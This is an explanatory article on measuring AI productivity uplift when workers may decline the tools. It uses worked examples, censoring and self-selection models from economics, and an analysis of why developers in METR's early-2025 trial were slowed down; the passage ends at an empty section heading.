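# Realized and potential AI productivity gains when workers can decline the tools

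## What potential and realized uplift mean

AI uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a worker's productivity. An uplift of 1x means no change, 2x means the worker is twice as productive, and 0.5x means half as productive. Much of the work on measuring uplift has focused on software development, where work already comes in separate tasks that can be timed. But developers mostly decide when to use AI, so "the speedup from AI" can mean several things even for a single person.

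In this example, a developer has four tasks to finish this week. The figures below are invented, and they include how long each task would take her with and without AI, though in practice nobody can observe both times for the same task.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Potential uplift | What she does | Hours she spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a new feature | 4 | 2 | 2x | Uses AI | 2 |
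| Write a script to convert old files | 3 | 1 | 3x | Uses AI | 1 |
| Fix a bug in code she knows well | 2 | 4 | 0.5x | Works by hand | 2 |
| Update the documentation | 1 | 1 | 1x | Works by hand | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | | | 6 |

On the two tasks where she used AI, her time fell from 7 hours to 3, a speedup of 2.33x. Over the whole list, it fell from 10 hours to 6, a speedup of 1.67x. If her employer had made her use AI for everything, she would have spent 8 hours, a speedup of 1.25x. All three numbers are correct, and she could reasonably give any of them to a manager who asked how much AI helps.

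Potential uplift is the speedup or slowdown she would get on a task if she used AI for it, whether or not she does. For the bug it is 0.5x, even though she never opens the tool. Realized uplift is the speedup she gets over all her work, given when she chooses to use AI. Forced-use uplift is the speedup she would get if she used AI on every task. As formulas:

realized uplift = hours for all tasks without AI ÷ hours she actually spends

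forced-use uplift = hours for all tasks without AI ÷ hours for all tasks with AI

A task she does by hand adds the same number of hours to the numerator and denominator of her realized uplift, so the poor potential uplift on the bug doesn't affect it. This is the intuition behind the claim that realized uplift cannot fall below 1x for someone who judges AI's effect correctly and can decline it freely.

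Potential and realized uplift are both ratios of time. They follow the definition in a note on task choice by METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, where uplift on a set of tasks is the time they take without AI divided by the time they take with it. This ratio is a fair measure of productivity only if the tasks stay the same and the finished work is equally good. Neither condition reliably holds in real offices, where people who get a new tool tend to take on different work.

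The developer also has to make her choices without seeing the table. She does each task once, either with AI or without it, and has to guess how long the other way would have taken. That guess is her perceived uplift, and METR points out that people decide how to spend their time based on perceived rather than actual uplift. The example assumes she guessed well. If she had wrongly expected AI to help with the bug, her week would have taken 8 hours instead of 6, and her realized uplift would have dropped from 1.67x to 1.25x, even though the tool's capabilities were the same.

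### Turning percentages into factors

Studies often report a percentage change in time where a reader might expect a factor. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the report of METR's first experiment with developers, define their result as the average completion time with AI allowed, divided by the average with AI disallowed, minus one. To get from there to uplift, add the one back and take the reciprocal:

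uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

The conversions below use three figures from METR's experiments. The 19% comes from Becker and colleagues, and the other two come from METR (2026), the February account of a second experiment.

| Change in time | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% less | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 4% less | 1 ÷ 0.96 | 1.04x |

The AI Futures Project (2026), a group that forecasts AI development, uses the same conversion to restate the second experiment's results as an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x.

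These reports use percentages for both time and speed, which can mislead readers. METR's February account described "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time. Because a negative speedup is literally a slowdown, a reader could take this as 0.82x when the correct figure is 1.22x (1/0.82). Becker and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that using "speedup" for a change in time was "a mild abuse of language", since the word properly refers to a rate. METR's note on task choice instead gives uplift as a percentage gain in productivity, so "+33%" there means 1.33x and needs no reciprocal. Readers therefore need to check whether a percentage describes time or speed before interpreting its sign.

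Equal percentage changes in time also don't produce equal changes in productivity. Cutting time by 50% doubles productivity, while adding 50% reduces it by only a third, to 0.67x. When the time savings are large, small differences in them change the uplift substantially. Taking 80% less time gives an uplift of 5x, and taking 90% less gives 10x. Converting a margin of error from time to uplift reverses its ends, because the longest time corresponds to the lowest uplift. METR's range around the 18% figure runs from 38% less time to 9% more, which becomes 0.92x to 1.61x.

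Average uplift also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two tasks take an hour each by hand, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The two uplifts, 2x and 0.5x, average 1.25x, but the tasks together now take two and a half hours instead of two, an uplift of 0.8x. For a person's total output, the right measure is the second one, total hours without AI divided by total hours with it. Becker and colleagues instead compare the logarithms of completion times, which would give exactly 1x here. Their method agrees with the ratio of average times when AI changes all task times by about the same proportion, but can differ from it when AI helps a lot on some tasks and hurts on others.

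### Randomizing permission and randomizing use

Nobody sees both columns of hours for the same task, so an analyst might compare the tasks a developer did with AI to the tasks she did without it. In the example, this comparison misses the time saved because she gave AI the tasks that would have taken longest by hand. Her two AI tasks took 3 hours in total, and so did her two tasks by hand. The analyst would see an average of an hour and a half per task either way and conclude that AI made no difference, although it saved her 4 hours that week.

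A randomized controlled trial is an experiment that makes this decision at random instead of leaving it to her. Researchers randomly assign each task, or each person, to a group that gets the treatment or a control group that doesn't. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how long a task is or how well AI would handle it, with enough tasks the two groups end up alike in everything except the treatment. The control group then fills in the missing column of the table, but only on average. No trial can show how long a particular task would have taken under the other condition.

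Researchers choose what the control group goes without, and that choice determines what the measured uplift means. Becker and colleagues barred generative AI from their control condition but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had AI and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. That design measures uplift over the older model, so its result can't be compared directly with uplift over unaided work.

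Trials also differ in what they randomize. Becker and colleagues asked developers to list real tasks from their own projects, then used a simulated coin flip to assign each task to one of two conditions. In the AI-disallowed condition, developers had to work without generative AI. In the AI-allowed condition, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none if they expected it not to help. The trial therefore randomized permission to use AI rather than actual use.

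Suppose researchers could run the example developer's week many times over, sometimes allowing her to use AI and sometimes not. She takes 6 hours when AI is allowed and 10 when it isn't, so the trial measures a realized uplift of 1.67x. Now suppose they keep the developer, tools and tasks the same but randomize use instead of permission, so that in the treatment condition she must do every task with AI. She takes 8 hours with AI and 10 without, so the trial measures a forced-use uplift of 1.25x.

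Which trial is better depends on the decision at hand. A trial that randomizes permission to use AI suits a company deciding whether to pay for subscriptions and let staff choose how much to use them, while a trial that randomizes use suits a company considering making AI use mandatory. In practice, permission is much easier to randomize, because it is hard to make people use a tool seriously. A developer told to use AI can ask it one question and then write the code herself.

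### Why forecasters want the number

Developers and researchers at AI companies use AI to build the next AI systems. If the tools make them faster, better systems arrive sooner and may speed up their work further. How quickly AI will come to improve itself depends partly on how strong this feedback loop already is, and uplift inside the companies is one way to measure its strength.

The AI Futures Project calls coding uplift, the speedup from AI on programming work alone, its favorite input for forecasting when AI will be able to take over coding at a leading AI company. In the simplest version of its method, the forecasters take today's uplift, subtract one so that "no effect" counts as zero, assume the remainder doubles at a steady pace, and calculate when it will reach the level they associate with full automation. A small disagreement about the starting point can change the forecast a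 lot. After subtracting one, uplifts of 1.04x and 1.2x become 0.04 and 0.2, which differ by a factor of five. That is a little over two doublings, or nearly a year at the five-month doubling time that one of the group's forecasters favors.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a related argument about time horizon, the usual measure of AI progress in software. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The paper suggests that this measure is probably too poorly defined to settle a key parameter of the forecast, and that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow that parameter more.

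Coding is only part of a researcher's work, however, and researchers are only part of what drives AI progress. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR therefore distinguishes coding uplift from two broader quantities. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including reading, planning and running experiments. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI doubles the speed of that half only, the day's work takes three quarters of the time, so a coding uplift of 2x becomes a researcher uplift of 1.33x. Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress as a whole. It is usually smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers do not create. Kwa adds that researcher uplift can be serial, as if every researcher worked twice as fast, or parallel, as if there were twice as many researchers. A forecast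 that uses a figure for one of these quantities as if it were another can be wrong even if the original measurement was perfect.

Outsiders have begun to check what is happening inside AI companies. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

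### Three choices that shape the measurements

Developers make three choices that affect what researchers find: whether to use AI on a task, whether to join a study, and which tasks to submit to it. The first choice changes how productive the developer is. The other two can change the published estimate without affecting her ordinary work.

Participants in a trial with a control group must do some of their work without AI, which can affect who joins. Suppose our developer, whose uplift is 1.67x, finds that too annoying and declines, while a colleague who gets only 1.1x from AI doesn't mind and signs up. A study of the people who agreed to take part would then find an uplift of 1.1x. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it only includes people who have already joined.

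Developers who do join may still hold tasks back, and METR ran into both problems in its second experiment. The developer in the example knows that the conversion script will take her one hour with AI and three without. If she submits it and the coin flip rules out AI, she loses two hours, so she may leave it off the list. Her remaining tasks take 7 hours without AI and 5 with permission to use it, so her measured uplift falls from 1.67x to 1.4x. If she also holds back the tests, only the bug and the documentation are left. She does both by hand even when AI is allowed, so her measured uplift is exactly 1x.

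## Why free choice should keep realized speedup at or above one

If workers are free to decline AI and correctly judge when it helps, their realized uplift cannot fall below 1x. A few lines of arithmetic prove this and also give the size of the gain above 1x, which depends heavily on how much AI's effect varies from task to task.

### Choosing task by task

Suppose task i takes t_i hours by hand and has potential uplift s_i, so it takes t_i ÷ s_i hours with AI. A worker who knows s_i and wants to finish as soon as possible uses AI if s_i is above 1 and works by hand if it is below 1. Her realized uplift on the task is whichever is larger, 1 or s_i:

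realized uplift on task i = max(1, s_i)

To get her uplift over all her work, add up the hours before dividing:

realized uplift = sum of t_i ÷ sum of (t_i ÷ max(1, s_i))

No task adds more hours to the second sum than to the first, so the ratio is never below 1. It equals 1 only if AI speeds up none of her tasks.

Here is an invented week with four tasks that each take two hours by hand:

| Potential uplift | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Hours with free choice |
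|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8x | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.25x | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4x | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Using AI for everything takes 8.6 hours, a forced-use uplift of 0.93x. When workers can choose when to use it, the work takes 6.1 hours, a realized uplift of 1.31x. The plain average of the four potential uplifts, 1.64x, would again be misleading.

The floor applies to each task, not to the average. If the worker facing 0.93x under forced use had to make one choice for the whole week, she would leave AI alone, and her realized uplift would be max(1, 0.93) = 1. But she makes four choices, which save her 1.9 hours, so her realized uplift is above 1. Picking the shorter time for each task never takes more hours overall than picking the shorter of the two totals, and usually takes fewer. A trial of forced use could therefore show a slowdown for people who gain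 a lot from the same tools in their ordinary work.

The gain also depends on how finely she can divide her work. Suppose the 0.5x task takes two hours by hand. With AI, the first hour's work takes 15 minutes, but the second hour's work takes 3 hours and 45 minutes. If she can use AI for the first half and do the second by hand, her week shrinks to 5.35 hours and her realized uplift rises to 1.50x. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, allows for partial use. It treats a worker and an AI tool as a team that shares the worker's time and attention, so the worker chooses how much to use the tool as well as whether to use it.

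Splitting a job with AI takes extra time, though, because she has to explain the work and check what comes back. Suppose a job has three steps that each take her an hour. AI does the first and last in 12 minutes each but needs 66 minutes for the middle one, and every handover between her and the AI takes 15 minutes. If she does the middle step herself, the job takes 1.9 hours. If she leaves it all to AI, it takes 1.5 hours, even though AI is slower than she is at the middle step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms automate sequences of steps, makes the general point that a firm may automate a step because AI does the neighboring ones, even if a person would do that step better in isolation. The floor of one still holds for the job as a whole, because she can choose to do it all by hand in 3 hours, but someone who timed only the middle step would see a slowdown.

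### Why variation between tasks helps

A worker with free choice keeps the gains from tasks that suit AI and avoids the losses from those that don't. For example, a worker might have two tasks that each take two hours without AI. One hypothetical tool leaves both times unchanged, while a second cuts one task to one hour but lengthens the other to three. If the worker must use the tool on both tasks, neither tool saves time, since the total is still four hours. If the worker can decline, the first tool still gives a speedup of 1x, but the second gives 1.33x, because the worker uses it only on the task it speeds up and finishes both in three hours. The holder of a stock option benefits from a volatile share price for the same reason, since they can let the option lapse if the price falls.

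With many tasks, a probability distribution can stand in for the list. Suppose the natural logarithm of potential uplift, ln s, follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, and the tasks are equally long by hand. (If they aren't, the distribution should weight each task by its hours.) Logarithms treat doubling and halving as equal and opposite, so when m is 0, an uplift of 2x is as common as one of 0.5x. Writing F for the standard normal distribution function, the share of her by-hand time that she can expect to spend is

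F(−m/d) + exp(−m + d²/2) · F((m − d²)/d)

and her realized uplift is 1 divided by this share. The opening term is the proportion of tasks that AI would slow down, which she does by hand in full. The exponential is the time she would need if she used AI for everything, again as a share of by-hand time, and the factor after it keeps only the part of that time that falls on tasks AI speeds up.

Take m = 0 and d = 0.7, so the median task has a potential uplift of 1x and about two thirds of tasks fall between 0.5x and 2x. Using AI for everything would take 1.28 times as long as working by hand, a forced-use uplift of 0.78x. A worker with free choice spends 0.5 + 1.28 × 0.242 = 0.81 of her by-hand time, a realized uplift of 1.24x. If a change in the tool doubles d to 1.4, forced-use uplift falls to 0.38x while realized uplift rises to 1.40x. With m = 0 she always does half her tasks by hand, so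 her realized uplift could not exceed 2x even if the tool finished the other half instantly.

The effects of AI seem to vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of task-level studies that usually found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers in both directions. These figures don't give a value for d, because they show how average effects differ between studies, while d measures the spread between tasks in one person's work. The spread between tasks could well be wider, because averaging over many tasks evens out the extremes.

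### What the floor hides

Free choice censors potential uplift at 1x, meaning that any value below 1x is recorded as 1x. If a tool would give 0.3x or 0.95x on a task, the worker declines it, and her realized uplift is 1x in either case. A developer could therefore make the tool three times as good without changing her hours. Once it improves by a further 5% or so, she begins to use it, and later improvements raise her realized uplift.

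Tasks differ, so the tool doesn't become worth using on all of them at once, and realized uplift rises slowly at first, then faster. The table applies the formula above with d fixed at 0.7. In each row, the tool is 65% better at every task than in the row before.

| Median potential uplift | Tasks AI would speed up | Forced-use uplift | Realized uplift | Share of her hours spent on tasks with AI |
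|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37x | 8% | 0.29x | 1.02x | 6% |
| 0.61x | 24% | 0.47x | 1.08x | 18% |
| 1x | 50% | 0.78x | 1.24x | 38% |
| 1.65x | 76% | 1.29x | 1.59x | 62% |
| 2.72x | 92% | 2.13x | 2.29x | 82% |

Forced-use uplift grows by 65% at every step, while realized uplift grows by only 6% at the first step and 44% at the last. Someone who watched only realized uplift would think that progress had accelerated, when the tool had been improving at a constant rate. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from early measurements, as forecasters of AI research do.

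The last column explains the pattern. When AI gets slightly better at every task, realized uplift rises by that improvement times the share of her hours she already spends on tasks with AI. A tool that is 10% better adds about 0.6% to her productivity in the top row, 4% in the middle row and 8% in the bottom row. Tasks where AI has only just become faster than working without it add almost nothing at first, because a task at 1.01x takes nearly the same time with or without AI.

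When AI's speedup on a task moves from 0.99x to 1.01x, a worker who is free to choose goes from never using it for that task to always using it, though she gains only about 1%. *The Directions of Technical Change* likewise finds that small improvements in capability can change usage a great deal for workers near the point of adoption, but not for others. Usage can therefore climb well before productivity does, and a rise in usage with no visible gain in output doesn't prove that workers are mistaken about the tools' benefits. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds another reason productivity gains may start slowly. When steps depend on each other, a slightly better AI may have little effect until it changes the best way to arrange the whole job. This delay is most likely early on, when AI quality is low.

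### Tobin's model of censored data

Economists have studied censoring since James Tobin's 1958 *Econometrica* paper on household spending. Tobin wanted to relate households' spending on durable goods, such as cars and appliances, to their circumstances, but many households had bought nothing. *Tobit Models* (Amemiya 1982), a survey of the methods that grew out of this work, explains the zeros by supposing that each household has a desired level of spending. If that level is below the price of the cheapest item available, the household buys nothing, and the data show a zero whether it almost bought something or never considered it.

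The standard version of the model has a hidden variable y*, which depends on known characteristics plus random variation. The researcher sees y* when it is positive and zero otherwise. Realized uplift fits this form exactly if y* is the logarithm of potential uplift s, because ln max(1, s) = max(0, ln s).

Fitting a straight line to such data by least squares gives biased results. Amemiya shows that the bias remains whether the researcher includes the zeros or drops them. For data that include the zeros, Amemiya reports a result by Greene. If the characteristics follow a normal distribution, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of observations above zero. If a quarter of households buy something, the line is a quarter as steep as it should be. A researcher who related realized uplift to a measure of a tool's quality would underestimate the effect of quality for the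 same reason.

Tobin's approach gets around this by assuming a shape for the hidden distribution and fitting it to both the zeros and the positive values. Suppose a developer uses AI on half her tasks, and the median uplift on those is 1.6x. If ln s is normal, the 50% share implies that m is 0, and the median of 1.6x then implies that d is 0.7. The formula for forced use gives 0.78x, although there is no data on her using AI for the other half.

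That answer depends on the assumed shape, since there are no data about the tasks she declined. Her forced-use uplift would be 1.20x if AI gave 0.95x on every one of them, and 0.51x if it gave 0.3x. Her usage and realized uplift would be the same in all three cases. Tobin also had an advantage because his data included how much each buying household spent, whereas nobody can observe the uplift on a single task.

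Amemiya distinguishes censored data, which still include the households that bought nothing and their characteristics, from truncated data, which leave those households out. Uplift trials can have both problems, since METR's second trial lost developers who did not want to work without AI.

### Roy's model of choosing between two occupations

In Tobin's model, the researcher sees how far each buyer is above the limit, but in uplift data the researcher usually sees only how long each task took using the method the developer chose. Uplift data are closer to a problem A. D. Roy described in 1951, in which villagers can either hunt or fish. Roy argued that people choose the occupation in which they expect to earn more, so researchers can't infer from the fishers' earnings what the hunters would earn if they fished. Economists at the time had presumed that the difference in average earnings between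 the two groups showed what a person would gain by switching, as Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*.

The same logic applies if we replace the villagers with tasks and the two occupations with using AI and working by hand. A developer has a bug to fix in code she knows well, which takes her 20 minutes by hand and would take 30 with AI. She also needs a script in a language she doesn't know, which takes her five hours by hand and two with AI. AI would finish the bug much sooner than the script, but she should give it the script, because that is the task on which it is faster than she is. Economists call this comparative advantage. Autor (2026) stresses in his lecture slides, *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, that the ratio between a person's two skills determines the choice, and that even the most productive fisher will hunt if the ratio favors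 hunting.

As in the earlier example, comparing the tasks she did with AI to those she did by hand is misleading. The script took six times as long as the bug, but she still chose well, because she spent 2 hours and 20 minutes in total and the opposite choices would have taken five and a half hours. Similarly, Autor points out that we can't learn anything about selection by comparing observed wages between occupations unless we know the underlying averages and how closely the two skills are correlated.

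Autor uses the normal distribution to work out which patterns of selection are possible. The people in one of the two occupations can be worse than average at it, but then the people in the other must be better than average at theirs. So a developer may give AI tasks that are unusually slow for it, as the script is, if they are even slower for her. In that case, the tasks she keeps must be ones she does faster than average.

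Roy's model also explains where d comes from. If the logarithms of her hours by hand and with AI have standard deviations h and a, and their correlation is r, then

d² = h² + a² − 2rha

A worker with free choice gains most from a tool whose strengths and weaknesses differ from her own. Suppose h and a are both 0.7, and m stays at 0. With a correlation of 0.9, nearly the same tasks are hard for AI as for her, so d is only 0.31 and realized uplift is 1.12x. With a correlation of 0.5, d is 0.7 and realized uplift is 1.24x. With no correlation, it is 1.31x.

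Honore and Heckman (1990) show in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that Roy's original model, in which log skills are normally distributed, implies less earnings inequality when people choose their occupations than when a lottery assigns them. Most of the model's main implications also hold for a broader class of distributions. For the developer with four tasks, the lottery would be a coin flip before each task that decided whether she used AI. Her expected time would be 8.3 hours, halfway between 8 and 8.6, and she would lose all of the gain from choosing.

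### What the floor assumes

An informal argument for the floor appeared in the comments on a post about METR's first trial by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A reader who had advised METR on the statistics argued that the skill ceiling for AI tools is "clearly at least *not being slowed down*", because developers could simply leave the tools alone. This is a claim about what people can achieve with enough experience, which is weaker than saying that nobody will ever be slower. Another reader wondered why the developers hadn't worked out which tasks AI slowed down and done those by hand, and guessed that learning this takes at least 10 to 20 hours of experimenting. The developers were free to decline AI, yet Becker and colleagues still measured an uplift of 0.84x, so at least one condition for the floor must have failed.

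For free choice to keep realized speedup at or above one, the worker's beliefs about AI must be correct, she must be able to go back to working by hand without penalty, nothing must push her toward AI except the time it saves, and her speed without AI must stay the same.

She needs to know only whether AI would speed a task up or slow it down, not by how much, and mistakes about tasks near 1x make little difference. Underestimating AI can shrink her gain, but only overestimating it can take her uplift below one. If the developer with four tasks wrongly thinks AI is useless for the 4x task, her week takes 7.6 hours and her uplift drops from 1.31x to 1.05x. If she instead wrongly expects AI to help with the 0.5x task, her week takes 8.1 hours and her uplift is 0.99x, because she loses slightly more time on that task than she saves on the others.

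Often she can't know whether AI will help until she tries it. Suppose she starts the 0.5x task with AI, gives up after 15 minutes and does it by hand. The task takes 2.25 hours, an uplift of 0.89x. If she does the same with the 0.8x task, her week takes 6.6 hours and her uplift is still 1.21x, because the other two tasks save more time than the failed attempts lose. In a week when AI helped with nothing, the same habit would leave her at 0.89x overall. If she judges the odds correctly, and tries AI only when the expected time saved exceeds the expected time lost to failure, her average uplift over many weeks stays at or above 1x, though some weeks may fall below it. A short study could easily cover a period when she is making attempts whose benefits come later.

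The max(1, s) rule also assumes that she chooses whichever way is faster. A manager who wants everyone to use AI can push her toward the forced-use figure, 0.93x in the example, without issuing a formal order. She might also freely accept 0.8x, knowing that she will be slower, if AI makes a dull task less tiring.

The remaining condition concerns the baseline. Realized uplift compares her hours with the hours she would need without AI, and using AI can change the second number. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models this with equations from earlier work by Caosun and Aral. A worker with skill S who uses AI at intensity u, from 0 for never to 1 for always, produces

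(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is what the tool contributes regardless of her skill, β is how much her judgment adds to the tool's contribution, and γ is how quickly further delegation becomes less useful. Practice without AI builds skill, and delegation displaces that practice, so if u stays constant, her skill settles at (1 − u) times its potential.

In an example with invented values (a potential skill of 1, α = 1.2, β = 0 and γ = 0.7), a worker who starts at full skill and cares only about today's output begins with light use of AI and an uplift of 1.01x. Her skill then declines a little, which makes AI relatively more attractive, so she uses it more. She ends up at an intensity of 0.5, with half her original skill and an output of 0.675. That is 1.35x what she could now produce unaided, but only 0.675x what she produced before she had AI. None of her choices lowered output on the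 day she made it. Because the decision-makers in *The Capability Transfer* consider the future, though they discount it, they would limit this decline somewhat. A trial that compared her work with and without AI at the end would report the 1.35x, since its control condition can measure only the skill she has left.

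## When workers free to decline AI are slowed down anyway

In early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took longer over their work when they were allowed to use AI than when they weren't, although nobody required them to use it. Becker and colleagues recruited them for METR's first trial from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and its repository held over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

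They completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. The study randomly allowed AI on 136 of these tasks and disallowed it on the other 110. When developers used AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the result applies to the tools of that time. In METR's follow-up, which began that August with newer tools, the raw estimates leaned toward a speedup.

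Before the randomization, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The tasks that landed in the AI-allowed condition happened to look slightly longer, at 116 minutes without AI against 106, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

ln T = α + β·A + δ·ln P + ε

Here T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, P is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. The constant α sets the overall level, and δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts. The change in time due to AI, exp(β) − 1, was an increase of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an uplift of 0.84x, with a range from 0.72x to 0.98x.

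Nobody had expected this, including the developers after they had finished.

| Estimate | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecasts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecasts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown is puzzling when developers were free to decline AI, but the developers seem to have used it on nearly every task. In screen recordings of 44 AI-allowed tasks, they prompted an AI model in all but 16.4%. That figure excludes AI autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. Developers used autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks. The people labeling the recordings started with the shorter ones, so the 16.4% share may differ for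 the full set.

The paper examines 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. It finds evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten, and it warns that the sample is too small to rely on any single comparison. Four of the five supported factors explain why AI had little potential to speed up these tasks: the developers knew their code very well, the repositories were large, the AI's output was unreliable, and much of what mattered about the code was not written down. A developer who knew this would have worked by hand, so only the fifth factor, over-optimism about AI, helps explain why developers used it anyway.

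### Mistaken beliefs

Suppose a worker perceives the uplift from using AI on a task as b × s, where s is the true potential uplift and b is the same for every task. She uses AI whenever b × s is above 1. The table applies this rule to the four two-hour tasks from the previous section, with potential uplifts of 0.5x, 0.8x, 1.25x and 4x.

| Belief factor b | Tasks she uses AI for | Hours | Realized uplift |
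|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 8 | 1.00x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.5 | 1.23x |
| 1 (correct) | 1.25x, 4x | 6.1 | 1.31x |
| 1.5 | 0.8x, 1.25x, 4x | 6.6 | 1.21x |
| 2.1 | All four | 8.6 | 0.93x |

Overestimating AI by a factor of 1.5 slows her down by only half an hour, because the one task she wrongly gives to AI takes only slightly longer with it. If she overestimates it by a factor of 2.1, she perceives even the 0.5x task as 1.05x, so she uses AI for everything and her uplift is 0.93x, the same as if she were forced to use it.

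This kind of error can do only limited harm. She never uses AI on a task with a potential uplift below 1/b, so no task takes more than b times as long as it would by hand, and her realized uplift can't fall below 1/b. METR's developers forecast 1.32x and got 0.84x, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.6. That would put the lower limit at roughly 0.63x, so an overestimate of this size could in principle account for the whole slowdown.

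It could do so only if most tasks had potential uplifts just below 1x. In the previous section's main example, about two thirds of tasks have potential uplifts within a factor of two of the median. If uplift varies that widely, overestimating it by a factor of 1.6 on every task adds at most about 3% to her total hours, however good or bad the tool is. The time she saves on tasks where AI helps a lot makes up for most of the time she loses on the others.

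Mistaken beliefs about uplift slow developers more when they don't distinguish between tasks. A developer who expects 1.32x on every task will use AI on every task, so her realized uplift will equal her forced-use uplift. Suppose the median potential uplift in the trial was 0.84x, with the same wide variation. AI would still have sped up about 40% of tasks, and a developer who could identify those tasks and used AI only on them would have reached a realized uplift of 1.16x.

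METR's developers seem to have been between these two cases. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks for which developers had forecast the largest speedups, and larger slowdowns on tasks with smaller forecast speedups. The forecasts were therefore useful for identifying which tasks suited AI, but they were too high overall. The share of tasks that AI helped with is unknown, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated from METR's public data that it could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

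### Why experience didn't correct the beliefs

The developers' estimate of the time AI saved fell only from 24% to 20% during the study. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. But they never saw how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken by hand, so they got no feedback showing that their estimates of the savings were wrong.

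Workers may also remember AI's successes better than its failures. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt, a participant in the trial, recalls estimating a speedup of 20% to 30% in the exit interview. Burckhardt suggests that watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time spent checking and correcting small mistakes is spread out and easy to forget.

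There is experimental evidence that using AI can make such errors worse. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on simple tasks that take under five minutes by hand, such as arithmetic and editing a sentence. In one study, some participants predicted completion times while others did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without a chatbot. The predictions implied that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Participants predicted times without AI accurately (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but expected tasks with AI to take 43 seconds when they took 86. They therefore expected an uplift of about 2.3x, 2.1 times the actual 1.09x. On the easier tasks, AI added 10 seconds, mostly because writing or pasting a prompt took longer than the task itself.

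Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, before letting them choose whether to use AI on two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to think it was faster. The tasks were short and done in a single session, so the results are weak evidence of what a programmer would learn over several months. But they show that people's beliefs about a tool can become less accurate after they use it repeatedly.

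METR considered the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed a more robust finding than the slowdown. The top of the confidence interval for speed is close to no effect, which is still far from what the developers believed. METR also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown would.

### Failed attempts

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. They often reviewed, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it, and one reported losing at least an hour this way before doing the task by hand. On AI-allowed tasks with labeled recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If these shares held for all AI-allowed tasks, the total equaled about 15% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI. That is close to the size of the slowdown, although developers spent some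 of this time on code they kept.

Failed attempts needn't slow a worker down on average if she knows how likely AI is to succeed, but the success rate she needs depends on how quickly she gives up. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and AI saves one hour if it works. If she gives up on a failing attempt after 15 minutes, trying AI saves time on average when it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If she takes an hour to give up, it has to succeed more than half the time. With a true success rate of 40%, giving up after 15 minutes saves her an average of 15 minutes per task, while giving up after an hour adds 12 minutes, an uplift of 0.91x.

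Participants described giving up on AI-generated code too late. Burckhardt asked an agent to write two rules for a program that checks coding style. It wrote one almost perfectly at the first attempt, but made no progress on the other while Burckhardt kept prompting it to fix the bug. Burckhardt later blamed the sunk cost fallacy and thought it would have been better to discard the code and start again. In an account published before the results came out, Well-Typed (2025), a company with two developers in the study, reported that AI often produced plausible code based on the wrong idea, and that trying to repair it was the biggest waste of time.

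This explanation is most convincing if developers were also over-optimistic. If they thought one more prompt would probably fix the problem, each decision to continue would have seemed reasonable, and the lost time could have added up without anyone noticing.

### Learning the tools

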